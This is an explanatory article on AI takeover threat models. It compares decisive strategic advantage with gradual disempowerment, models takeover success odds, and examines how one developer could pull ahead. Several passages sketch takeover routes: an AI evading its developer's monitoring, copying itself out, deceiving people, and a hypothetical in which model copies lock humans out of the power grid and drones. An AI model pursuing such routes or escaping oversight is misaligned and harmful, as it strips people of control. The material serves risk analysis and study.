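# Decisive strategic advantage and gradual transfer of control to AI

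## The two accounts and where they came from

Researchers who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human control of the world describe two broad ways it might happen. In one, a single AI system, or a company or government that commands one, gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it becomes so much more capable than everyone else that it could win any contest it chose to start. In the other, called gradual disempowerment, people gradually hand their work and decisions to many AI systems until humans no longer control anything important, possibly without anyone ever trying to seize power. Either could end in an AI takeover, in which control over the future passes from humans to AI systems, whether or not those systems kill anyone.

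### Decisive strategic advantage

The older account is the one with a single winner, and its standard statement is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defines an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other means is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The book draws on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed. The idea is that an AI able to improve AI designs would produce a better designer, which would in turn produce a better one, so that capability could far exceed the human level in a short time.

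A decisive strategic advantage is hard to achieve, and the capability it requires changes over time. The EA Forum's online glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes dominating the world from threatening to destroy it, because dominating it may require withstanding any attack that rivals can mount, now or later.

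Some arguments assume even more than Bostrom's definition does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, observes that the classic case for expecting a takeover assumes a superintelligent AI that could take over very easily and by very many routes. Such an AI would have little risk of failing, and if its goals ruled out one route, such as killing people, it could probably find another. Without this assumption, it takes much more argument to get from "ruling the world would be useful to this AI" to "this AI will try".

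Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already used the term "singleton" for the world order that might follow if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage. A singleton has one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The agency could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows because everyone else enforces it. A world government would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton can also form without conquest. Bostrom thought that support for one could build gradually if the world needed it to stop arms races and similar problems, and those problems became more pressing. States could therefore form a singleton by treaty even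 if none of them had a decisive strategic advantage, and a state with that advantage might leave the others alone instead of forming a singleton.

The definition doesn't specify who holds the advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, lists the possible holders Bostrom allows as human beings, governments, emulated brains (human minds copied into software) and computers. Much recent writing focuses on states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence can easily disarm everyone else, and an "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will lose control of the superintelligence. Supporters of both expect roughly the same pace and extent of AI progress, but they disagree about whether the operators can keep control of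 what they have built. That determines whether the winner is the AI or the state or company operating it.

An actor can also have the advantage without using it. The usual example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells from Bostrom's book. Bertrand Russell at times favoured a preventive nuclear war, as did the game theory pioneer John von Neumann. The United States instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put its weapons under an international agency. Stalin saw that the West could outvote the Soviet Union there, and the plan collapsed. The monopoly ended three years later. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* draws the lesson that whoever gets superintelligence first will have a strong incentive to use it, perhaps through a bloodless change of regime.

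Atomic bombs would have let the United States destroy Soviet cities, but the definition requires the ability to govern the world, and it is far from clear that the bombs would have provided that. The example still shows that a country with a large, temporary lead can let it lapse.

Bostrom thought an AI might not hold back as the Americans did, for three reasons. States rarely gamble everything they have for a chance at more, but an AI might. A government has to hold its factions together, while an AI would have none. And an AI could have ways to disarm its rivals without loss of life, which would remove the moral and political concerns that weighed on the Americans. But easy, bloodless disarmament would tempt a human government just as much. The point about factions is also doubtful, because an AI can run as many copies at once, and Carlsmith notes that copies of one model could each want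 power for themselves. The remaining reason, willingness to gamble, depends on what goals the AI turns out to have.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the rival account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. Firms and governments keep choosing AI over people because it is more competitive, until they no longer depend on people enough to have to serve them. This requires neither a sudden jump in AI capability nor a coordinated bid for power. Eventually humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe even if it happens without a fight.

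Kulveit and colleagues contrast this gradual transfer of control with the scenario that has motivated most work on the subject, in which misaligned systems (systems whose goals differ from what people want) act abruptly to secure a decisive strategic advantage, possibly after a period of deception. Getting every model to do what its designers intend would remove the danger in that scenario. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not be enough to prevent a gradual loss of control, because obedient systems can displace people too.

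Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses Kulveit and colleagues' account together with a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also from 2025, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other lesser harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that in both accounts societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether humans would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion in favour of replacement, though that answer may or may not be good enough.

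### Three questions in one contrast

The two accounts look like opposites because they differ on three questions: whether power ends up with one system or many, whether it moves abruptly or slowly, and whether anyone tries to seize it. In the first account, a lone superintelligence seizes power abruptly, while in gradual disempowerment power passes slowly to many systems without anyone trying to seize it. The answers to these questions can vary independently, and some classifications of AI risk already treat them separately. For instance, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has separate entries for intent and the number of agents, and lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent.

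An attempt to seize power can involve many AI systems, and they need not be allies. Carlsmith describes a case in which one company's leading model goes rogue, people turn to another company's model for help, and that model also goes rogue, with no deal between the two. Slow change can also end abruptly. In some accounts, small harms wear down a society's resilience until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. A single system could also conceivably come to run most of the world without aiming to, because every customer preferred it to the alternatives.

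For a mixed case, suppose that AI capability grows in small steps for fifteen years. Companies let AI systems handle purchasing, then logistics, then the power grid, and armies do the same with supply lines and drones. Each step saves money and nothing goes badly wrong. In the fifteenth year, thousands of copies of one widely used model, which share a goal that nobody intended, lock the human operators out of the grid and the drones over a single weekend. The seizure is abrupt and deliberate, but it works only because companies and armies had peacefully handed over control during the previous fourteen years. Someone who watched only for jumps in capability would have missed it, as would someone who assumed that slow progress leaves time to react.

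### What AI power implies for people

AI systems gaining power doesn't by itself mean that humans lose it. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, traces the confusion between these claims to two meanings of "power". Power *over* people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and anyone who holds it illegitimately disempowers someone else by definition. But one person can gain power *to* do things without others losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth and can do more with it, and the patients can do more as well. The standard argument that AI systems would seek power rests on the observation that money, computers and other resources help with almost any goal. That argument concerns power to do things, and it needs a further step to show that AI systems would hold power over anyone.

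Bales considers three forms of human loss that might supply that step. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, and disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation. A takeover, understood as AI control over the future, is disenfranchisement almost by definition, but it does not entail incapacitation, let alone extinction. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society here, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People would live well but have no influence over nearly everything that happened in the galaxy.

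The arguments for worse outcomes need stronger premises. One is that some AI systems will have goals of very wide scope. A trading system built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might strip people of resources they need, whereas a system built to give advice on one trade in the next minute would have no reason to. Another premise is that AI systems that seek to control people will fall in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower humans but still weak enough to gain from human labour or to fear human resistance. Even there, trade might serve them better than force, as it often does between nations. An AI that only took resources would not need to be in this zone, since it could ruin people while ignoring them. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if one grants what Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume,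 but that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative.

This verdict applies only to what Bales calls "takeover", in which AI systems actively seize power. Bales sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together displace humans from control without aiming to, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Doubts about limitless goals are therefore a strong objection to the account of a single AI system seizing power, but only a weak one to gradual disempowerment.

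### The takeover-odds curve

Where there is a takeover attempt, much depends on how the chance of success changes as AI improves. The takeover-odds curve plots the probability that an AI's takeover attempt would succeed against the AI's capability. The probability is zero for a pocket calculator and close to one for a system with a decisive strategic advantage. A steep curve climbs from near 0 to near 1 over a small gain in capability, and a shallow curve does so over a large one. In the middle range, roughly 5% to 95%, an attempt could plausibly go either way.

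The "if" is essential because the curve does not give the chance that an AI will make an attempt. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on those odds, but also on how much she likes her job, wants the money if she has to live on the run, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. Whether an AI tries to seize power likewise depends on more than its odds of success. An AI lower on the curve can therefore pose a greater risk if it is more likely to try. To use invented numbers, an AI with a 90% chance of success and a 1% chance of trying poses a 0.9% risk of a successful seizure, while one with a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of trying poses a 5% risk.

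The curve also doesn't give the total risk, even when multiplied by the chance of an attempt, because humans could lose control without any attempt. Gradual loss of control can still shift the curve, because an AI of fixed ability is more likely to succeed in a world where AI systems already run the power grid than in one where people do. Each curve therefore applies to a particular state of the world and a particular attacker, which could be one AI, a coalition of AIs, or a developer with an AI at its command.

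The horizontal axis measures capability rather than time, so a steep curve does not necessarily mean fast change. An intelligence explosion could move the world along a shallow curve within months, and a stall in research could leave it at the foot of a steep one for years. There is also no agreed unit of capability. *Don't Fear the Reaper* objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that allows measurement, and the same objection applies to the curve. Stretching the horizontal scale makes a steep line shallow, so a claim about steepness means little unless it specifies what counts as a small gain, such as a doubling of computing power or one new generation of models.

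## What makes the odds of a successful takeover rise sharply or slowly

There is no record of takeover attempts from which to measure how sharply the odds of success rise, so any view has to come from reasoning about the factors involved. These are how much an advantage in strength matters in a conflict, how many things have to go right, how many attempts the attacker gets, and how fast the defenders improve.

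### Strength and the odds of winning

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, which are formulas that convert the resources each side commits into each side's chance of winning. They apply them to wars, lawsuits and election campaigns. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it to study competition for government favours. If r is one side's strength divided by its opponent's, that side's chance of winning is

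p = r^m / (r^m + 1)

where m says how far an edge decides the outcome. Equal sides have a 50% chance each, whatever the value of m. For a side twice as strong as its opponent, m = 4 gives 2^4 = 16, so its chance is 16/17, or 94%. With m = 0.5, the same edge is worth little more than a coin toss.

| m | Chance of winning at twice the opponent's strength | Strength needed for a 95% chance | Growth in relative strength from 5% to 95% |
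|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 361 times the opponent's | about 130,000-fold |
| 1 | 67% | 19 times | 361-fold |
| 4 | 94% | 2.1 times | 4.4-fold |

The right-hand column shows the width of the middle range of odds. If m is 4, an AI crosses that range by growing about four times stronger relative to its opponents, so the curve is steep. If m is 1 or less, the AI could become hundreds of times stronger and still face a real chance of losing.

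Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' strength instead of the ratio. The odds follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped: it starts flat, climbs and levels off. The curve is steepest where the sides are equal, which fits the military experience that going from slightly weaker to slightly stronger than the enemy brings an enormous gain. Even a side that commits nothing has some chance of success, about 2% against an opponent's 100 units with one of the slopes Hirshleifer plots. Under Tullock's formula, it would have none.

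The choice between the two formulas matters when both sides are growing stronger. Suppose an attacker has 120 units of strength and the defenders have 100, and then both double. The ratio is unchanged, so Tullock's formula gives the same odds. The difference grows from 20 to 40, so Hirshleifer's formula, with the same slope, raises the attacker's chance from 69% to 83%. If AI makes everyone more powerful at the same rate, a modest edge could therefore become decisive under Hirshleifer's formula but not under Tullock's.

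Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suited conflicts resembling an open battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference version suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, however, Hwang reports no consensus about which is more empirically plausible. As m grows without limit in Tullock's version, the stronger side always wins, which is what Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat assume. Any lead would then be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Past wars offer little guide to the value of m for a conflict between AI systems and people, and it probably varies with the kind of fighting.

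### Plans with many steps

Most takeover scenarios describe a plan with many steps, rather than the single clash that a contest function models. An AI might have to evade its developer's monitoring, copy itself to outside computers, raise money, persuade or deceive people, and stay hidden throughout. If every step has to work and the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A ten-step plan succeeds about 0.1% of the time if each step has a 50% chance of working, 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance, and 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance. Smooth growth in skill can therefore make the odds of a takeover rise sharply, even though an improvement from 90% to 99% would be hard to notice at any single step.

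*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can finish given its reliability per step. If that reliability is p, the chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases the length of task a model has even odds of finishing from 69 steps to 693.

They also tested models on a task that needed no planning. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the experimenters named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of those that answered without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models that reasoned in writing did much better, and GPT-5, a leading model of the time, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

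However, whether many-step plans make the curve steep depends on the scale. A ten-step plan enters the middle range of odds at 74% reliability per step and leaves it at 99.5%. A hundred-step plan enters at 97% and leaves at 99.95%, so its curve is far steeper when plotted against reliability. But if each halving of the error rate counts as an equal step, the two curves are about equally steep, because both plans cross the middle range when the error rate falls by a factor of 50 to 60, or nearly six halvings.

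Error rates may be a better guide to AI progress than success rates. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) combines two regularities: error rates fall as a power of the computing power used in training, and that computing power grows exponentially. The error per step then falls by a constant factor each year, and the length of task a model can complete rises exponentially. If that holds, adding steps to a takeover plan delays the rise in the odds of success but doesn't make it faster. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of software task AI agents could complete half the time doubled every 207 days. If the error rate halves with each doubling, six halvings would take roughly three and a half years. Faster progress would shorten this in proportion, and nobody knows whether skills useful for a takeover improve at the same rate as programming.

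### Retries, alternative routes and shared causes of failure

An attacker that gets more than one try needs less skill. The table shows the attacker's chance of success in three cases: a ten-step plan with a single try, the same plan with a second try at any step that fails, and five separate ten-step plans of which only one has to work.

| Reliability per step | Single try | One retry at each step | Five independent plans |
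|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 43% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 88% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Retries make the curve steeper as well as shifting it towards lower capability. An AI with a 10% error rate fails twice in a row only 1% of the time, and each halving of the error rate cuts the chance of a double failure by three-quarters. The plan's odds of success therefore cross the middle range in about three halvings instead of six.

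Both kinds of second chance have conditions. A retry is only possible if the failure does no lasting damage. A model that fails to break into one server can try another, but a model whose developer catches it copying itself may never run again, and people may learn from the incident. A retry also helps only if it can turn out differently. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, which looked at sets of repeated runs by the same agent on the same task. In 83% of the sets, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent. An agent that fails a task will usually fail it again, so the retry column overstates how much retries help.

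Within a single plan, shared causes have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of ten steps, and the only cause of failure is a single weakness that ruins either all the steps or none. The whole plan then works 90% of the time, compared with 35% if the steps were independent. This bears on a common sceptical argument. Steckler, who has commanded a military company equipped with attack helicopters and drones, grants in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that no single obstacle to a military takeover is insurmountable, but argues that their "compounding unlikelihood" makes the worst cases improbable. Multiplying the chances of each step is right only if each chance assumes that the earlier steps worked. An AI that gets past the first few obstacles has shown that it is very capable, so its estimated chances at the next one should rise.

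Steckler makes a better point about time. Military equipment is mostly guarded, operated by people and disconnected from the internet, so an AI would have to wait for armies to replace it or build weapons of its own. People would grow more alert in the meantime, which would make the later steps harder, especially on slow routes. Steckler also lists three broad approaches (seizing existing weapons, building new ones and persuading militaries to stand down), and an attacker could try whichever looked best or combine them. Having more routes available can only raise the overall odds of success, even though the odds of completing any one route fall with each obstacle along it.

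One error can also make later errors more likely. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier turns, its accuracy on later turns dropped, and it dropped further as they inserted more. Larger models had the same problem, though models that reasoned before answering did not. But agents can notice and correct their mistakes, which a simple product of probabilities leaves out. Long tasks remain difficult for recent models. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of code that simulates three-dimensional scenes, scores on one task fell steadily as the number of stages grew, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra dropped to roughly a fifth of its short-task score by 13 stages. The same model held up much better inside OpenAI's own coding tool, so performance on long tasks depends partly on the software around the model.

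Researchers also disagree about whether an AI agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a human. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR found them to be a quarter to a sixth as long, and by 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task proceeds. This would make a takeover attempt more dangerous, since an AI that got through the early stages would be likely to finish.

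Zhao shows that the data Ord relied on cannot establish a decline in the risk of failure per minute. If half of all tasks carry a high constant risk and half carry a low one, the long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be low-risk. The average risk then appears to fall with task length even though it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative. For five leading models in METR's older data, these runs are evidence against a declining risk, but only under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. The result from newer data depends on how METR obtained the human times.

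The same averaging can mislead anyone who forecasts takeover odds. If a plan always fails below some level of skill and always works above it, but nobody knows where that level is, an honest forecaster will draw a curve that rises slowly, because the threshold could be almost anywhere. The real odds jump from 0% to 100% at the threshold. A forecast of 40% could therefore mean that an attempt is a gamble, or that the outcome is already fixed and the forecaster doesn't know which way.

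### The argument from unreliable agents

Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that today's AI agents may be too erratic to take over if plans have many steps and mistakes are costly. Every scenario for a sudden takeover requires sustained good performance, such as running a criminal enterprise for months without getting caught. Headline scores can hide how far models are from that. A model that succeeds on 80% of tries will succeed at least once in four tries 99.8% of the time, but all four times only 41% of the time. On a test of real tax work that Skorburg cites, the best models were right 78% of the time on one attempt and 29% of the time on five attempts in a row.

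Skorburg relies heavily on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline service requests, five times each. The tests included reworded instructions and deliberately broken tools. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

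The same gap appears on much simpler questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right on every try and on every close variant of a question, their average score fell to 86%.

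This exam doesn't measure takeover skills. It consists of single questions with no actions to take, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a model could do badly on it and still be excellent at hacking. It does show that a model can be nearly perfect on average and still fail often enough to spoil a plan with many steps. The tests by Rabanser and colleagues are more relevant because they involve taking actions, but rebooking flights is very different from deceiving a security team.

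There is also a problem with using their results to argue that takeover odds have hardly moved, because they designed their measures to be independent of how often a model succeeds. On their measure of consistent outcomes, an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. If an agent went from succeeding 10% of the time on every task to succeeding 50% of the time, its consistency score would fall from 0.64 to zero, even though its chance of completing a long plan would have improved greatly. A takeover requires getting every necessary step right, and the chance of that depends on average skill and consistency together.

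METR's older results are less comforting on that combined measure, because they suggest that the need for reliability delays agents more than it stops them. The length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time doubled every 204 days, almost the same pace as for tasks they could complete 50% of the time. If the 80% lengths are four to six times shorter, agents reached an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length about 13 to 17 months after they reached 50%. Under Ord's original model, a 99% success rate would come perhaps three and a half years after 50%, but METR had too little data to measure task lengths at such high success rates.

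Skorburg accepts that the gap between capability and reliability will eventually close. The argument is therefore about the current odds of a takeover, and it gives no reason to think they will rise slowly. If reliability is what AI lacks, and the chance of a successful takeover is the product of the chances of success at many steps, the odds could rise quickly once AI becomes reliable.

### From capability to time

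How long the world spends with the odds in doubt depends on both the curve and the speed of progress. Take a logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x is the AI's capability, x₀ is the capability at which the odds are even, and k is the slope. The odds are 5% when x is 2.94/k below x₀ and 95% when x is the same distance above it (2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, because odds of 95% are 19 to 1). The middle range is therefore about 5.9/k units of capability wide. If capability grows by g units a year, it lasts about 5.9/(kg) years.

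With k = 2 and g = 1, the middle range lasts 2.9 years. If an intelligence explosion raised g to 10 without changing the curve, the middle range would last three and a half months. Tullock's formula has the same form if x is the natural logarithm of relative strength and m replaces k. At m = 4, an attacker whose relative strength doubled every year would take 2.1 years to go from a 5% to a 95% chance of success.

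Only the product of k and g appears in the formula, so people who argue about the speed of AI progress and those who argue about the steepness of the curve may in practice be arguing about the same number. That product determines how long governments and companies have to react, and how long an AI might have to weigh a risky attempt against waiting.

### Defences, rivals and separate thresholds

The calculation so far assumes that the defenders do not improve. If they improve by h units a year, the attacker gains on them by only g − h units a year, and the middle range lasts 5.9/(k(g − h)) years. With k = 2, g = 1 and h = 0.5, it lasts 5.9 years, twice as long as before. If h equals g, the odds stop rising, however capable the AI becomes in absolute terms. Stronger defences also reduce the attacker's odds more when m is high, because an advantage in strength then matters more. If an attacker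 is twice as strong as the defenders and they double their strength, its odds fall from 94% to 50% when m is 4, but only from 59% to 50% when m is 0.5.

Competition among AI systems makes it harder for any one of them to win, but it doesn't necessarily keep people in control, because the rival systems may not side with the defenders. With several contestants, Tullock's formula gives each one's chance of winning as its strength raised to the power m, divided by the sum of all the contestants' strengths raised to that power. If m = 4, an AI with strength 2 has a 94% chance of winning against humanity with strength 1. A second AI of strength 2 that wants power for itself cuts the first one's chance to 48%, but humanity's chance also falls, from 6% to 3%. If the second AI instead fights alongside people and their strengths add up, the attacker's chance drops to 16%.

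Measuring capability on a single scale may be a mistake. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates four quantities. Intelligence is skill at choosing which ideas to test, and knowledge is what the AI can already look up. Control is the set of actions that its permissions and tools allow, and competence is the ability to produce large effects reliably. Each has its own threshold, and Luuk uses them to break a fast catastrophe into six conditions. A superintelligent AI must exist. It must know enough at the outset or, as a further condition, learn the rest fast. It must then convert that knowledge fast into control over something critical. Its knowledge and control must together amount to competence, and it must promptly misuse that competence. "Fast" here means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks.

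Luuk tested parts of this chain in a simulation. An agent works through a pool of hypotheses, most of which lead nowhere and some of which it can test only after confirming others. Its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. Every test takes a fixed time, which is 100 times longer in the physical setting than in the digital one. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed about 900 units of time in the physical setting, compared with about 9 in the digital one. In the digital setting, an agent that chose well 90% of the time finished 8.6 times faster than one that did so 10% of the time. Making the agent wait for authorisation at ten points reduced that advantage to 2.8 times.

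Some of this follows from how Luuk built the model. The smarter agent's advantage cannot exceed the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 9 in this comparison, and no agent can invent a faster experiment or run several at once. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration and leaves out races between competitors, which might push companies to remove the authorisation steps that slow the agent down. Luuk also accepts that the protection is weak where everything happens on computers, because tests there are quick and an AI might gain control before anyone reacts.

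The separate thresholds still hold despite these objections, and they change how the curve should look. More intelligence does little to raise the odds of a successful takeover by an AI that lacks access to anything important, so those odds could stay flat through several generations of models. They could then jump in a day because a company gave an existing model authority over a power grid. A plot of the odds against intelligence alone would show a sharp rise, even though no leap in intelligence caused it.

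Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* estimates the risk at three levels of capability, defined by how much AI speeds up AI research. Redwood, which studies how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely, puts the risk from systems that speed up research threefold at 0.25%, meaning that the danger is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The estimate rises to about 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for systems just able to automate the research completely. All three estimates assume that the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, and Redwood calls them very uncertain.

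Redwood gives three reasons for the increase across these three figures: more capable systems are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, people will use them more and give them more freedom to act, and they are better at escaping control and winning power. The estimates therefore combine the chance that an AI makes an attempt with the chance that the attempt succeeds. They also include harms short of a takeover, so they don't measure takeover odds alone.

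As a hypothetical example, if the chance of a takeover attempt rose from 5% to 50% between the lowest level and the highest, and the chance of an attempt succeeding also rose from 5% to 50%, the risk of a successful takeover would rise from 0.25% to 25%. The risk would increase a hundredfold while the chance of an attempt succeeding increased only tenfold, and an attempt at the highest level would still fail half the time.

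### What each account needs from the curve

The single-superiority account requires one actor's odds to come close to 1 before anyone else can respond. A steep curve helps, but the speed of progress and the gap to the nearest rival matter just as much. Suppose two AI developers follow the same logistic curve with k = 2, each with its odds calculated against the human defenders alone, and one is three months ahead. At g = 1, the follower is already at 92% when the leader reaches 95%, so the leader could hardly count on beating its rival as well. At g = 10, the follower is only at 11% when the leader reaches 95%, so the same lead could be decisive. Even then, the leader has to get through three and a half months in which rivals might steal its methods, a government might intervene or defenders might block the routes it planned to use.

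Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI to succeed at a takeover, so it could happen in full even if every AI's odds of success stayed near zero. A low m, long plans, unreliable agents and strong defences are all reasons to doubt that one AI could seize the world, but they don't give companies a reason to keep their human staff.

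## How one developer or one AI could pull far ahead

One actor could win any contest only if its AI got far ahead of everyone else's and stayed ahead long enough for the advantage to matter. The usual explanation of how this could happen is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

### AI research done by AI

AI companies already use AI for part of their own research. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Using AI for this research creates a feedback loop, in which better AI can do more research and more research can produce better AI. If AI took over all of the work, progress would no longer depend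 on how many researchers a company could hire.

Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and work faster in proportion to the quality of their software. Suppose also that each doubling of the total research done so far yields r doublings of software quality. Each doubling of quality then takes

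2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. With r = 2 it takes 71% as long, so progress accelerates, and with r = 0.5 it takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take about ten months when r = 2 and about 256 years when r = 0.5. Real research also needs computers for experiments, and a shortage of them could hold it back even if r is high.

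The loop doesn't put anyone ahead by itself, however fast it runs. If every developer got every discovery immediately, no gap would open between them. Suppose instead that r = 2 and two developers run the loop separately, one starting three months before the other. When the leader completes its first doubling, its software is twice as good as the follower's. When it completes its tenth, its software is more than 100 times as good, although the follower is still only three months behind. If the follower could copy everything within a month, the leader's software would be about 17 times as good at that point. So whether one actor can dominate depends less on the speed of the loop than on which developers get the discoveries and how soon.

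### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

Many researchers expect AI progress to look more like the Industrial Revolution than a sudden jump by one project, with continuous growth spread among many competitors who trade with and steal from each other. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano summed up this expectation as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this view for the sake of argument and still put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

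The argument starts from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. A great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have conquered the world, but none got that far ahead. If progress is 10 times faster, a 3-year lead is worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be, and if it is 100 times faster, 0.3 years is enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

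Critics had objected that, to pull far ahead, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which each project publishes some of its discoveries and keeps others secret. Every project can use all the public discoveries and its own secret ones, so the leader only needs a larger stock of secrets than any other project. Kokotajlo expected these secrets to last, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that wouldn't speed up 10 or 100 times. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks much more than one company.

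In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and a one-year lead shrinks to six months while everything accelerates. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, those six months correspond to 5 to 50 years of it, not the 15 to 150 years Kokotajlo gave. The lower end is well short of 30 years.

### Kokotajlo's correction

Within months Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). The original argument had confused two measures of a lead, the number of discoveries that rivals lack and the time they would need to catch up.

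A leader's advantage can grow in number of discoveries while shrinking in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret discoveries and its rival gains 100 a year, so the lead is 3 years. The pace then rises to 1,000 discoveries a year, of which the leader makes 10% and keeps them secret, while the other 900 are public. After a year the leader is 400 discoveries ahead, a third more than before. But the rival now gains 900 a year, so it could make up the difference in about 0.4 years, less than a fifth of the original 3.

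Kokotajlo compares the developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them hardly changes, but the time it takes to cover that distance falls sharply.

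Measuring leads in discoveries instead of years makes the error easier to see. At 100 discoveries a year, a 30-year lead is 3,000 discoveries, and so is a 3-year lead at 1,000 a year. The claim that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster therefore means that domination always takes a lead of about 3,000 discoveries. A leader that starts 300 discoveries ahead doesn't get closer to 3,000 just because everyone speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout a fast but widely shared takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

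### What could rescue the argument

One possibility is that the leader makes a large share of all the progress itself. The table shows how long a leader that starts with 300 secret discoveries would need to reach 3,000, if none of its secrets leak and its rivals have none of their own.

| Discoveries per year, all developers | Leader makes and hoards 10% | Leader makes and hoards 30% |
|---|---|---|
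| 1,000 | 27 years | 9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.7 years | 0.9 years |

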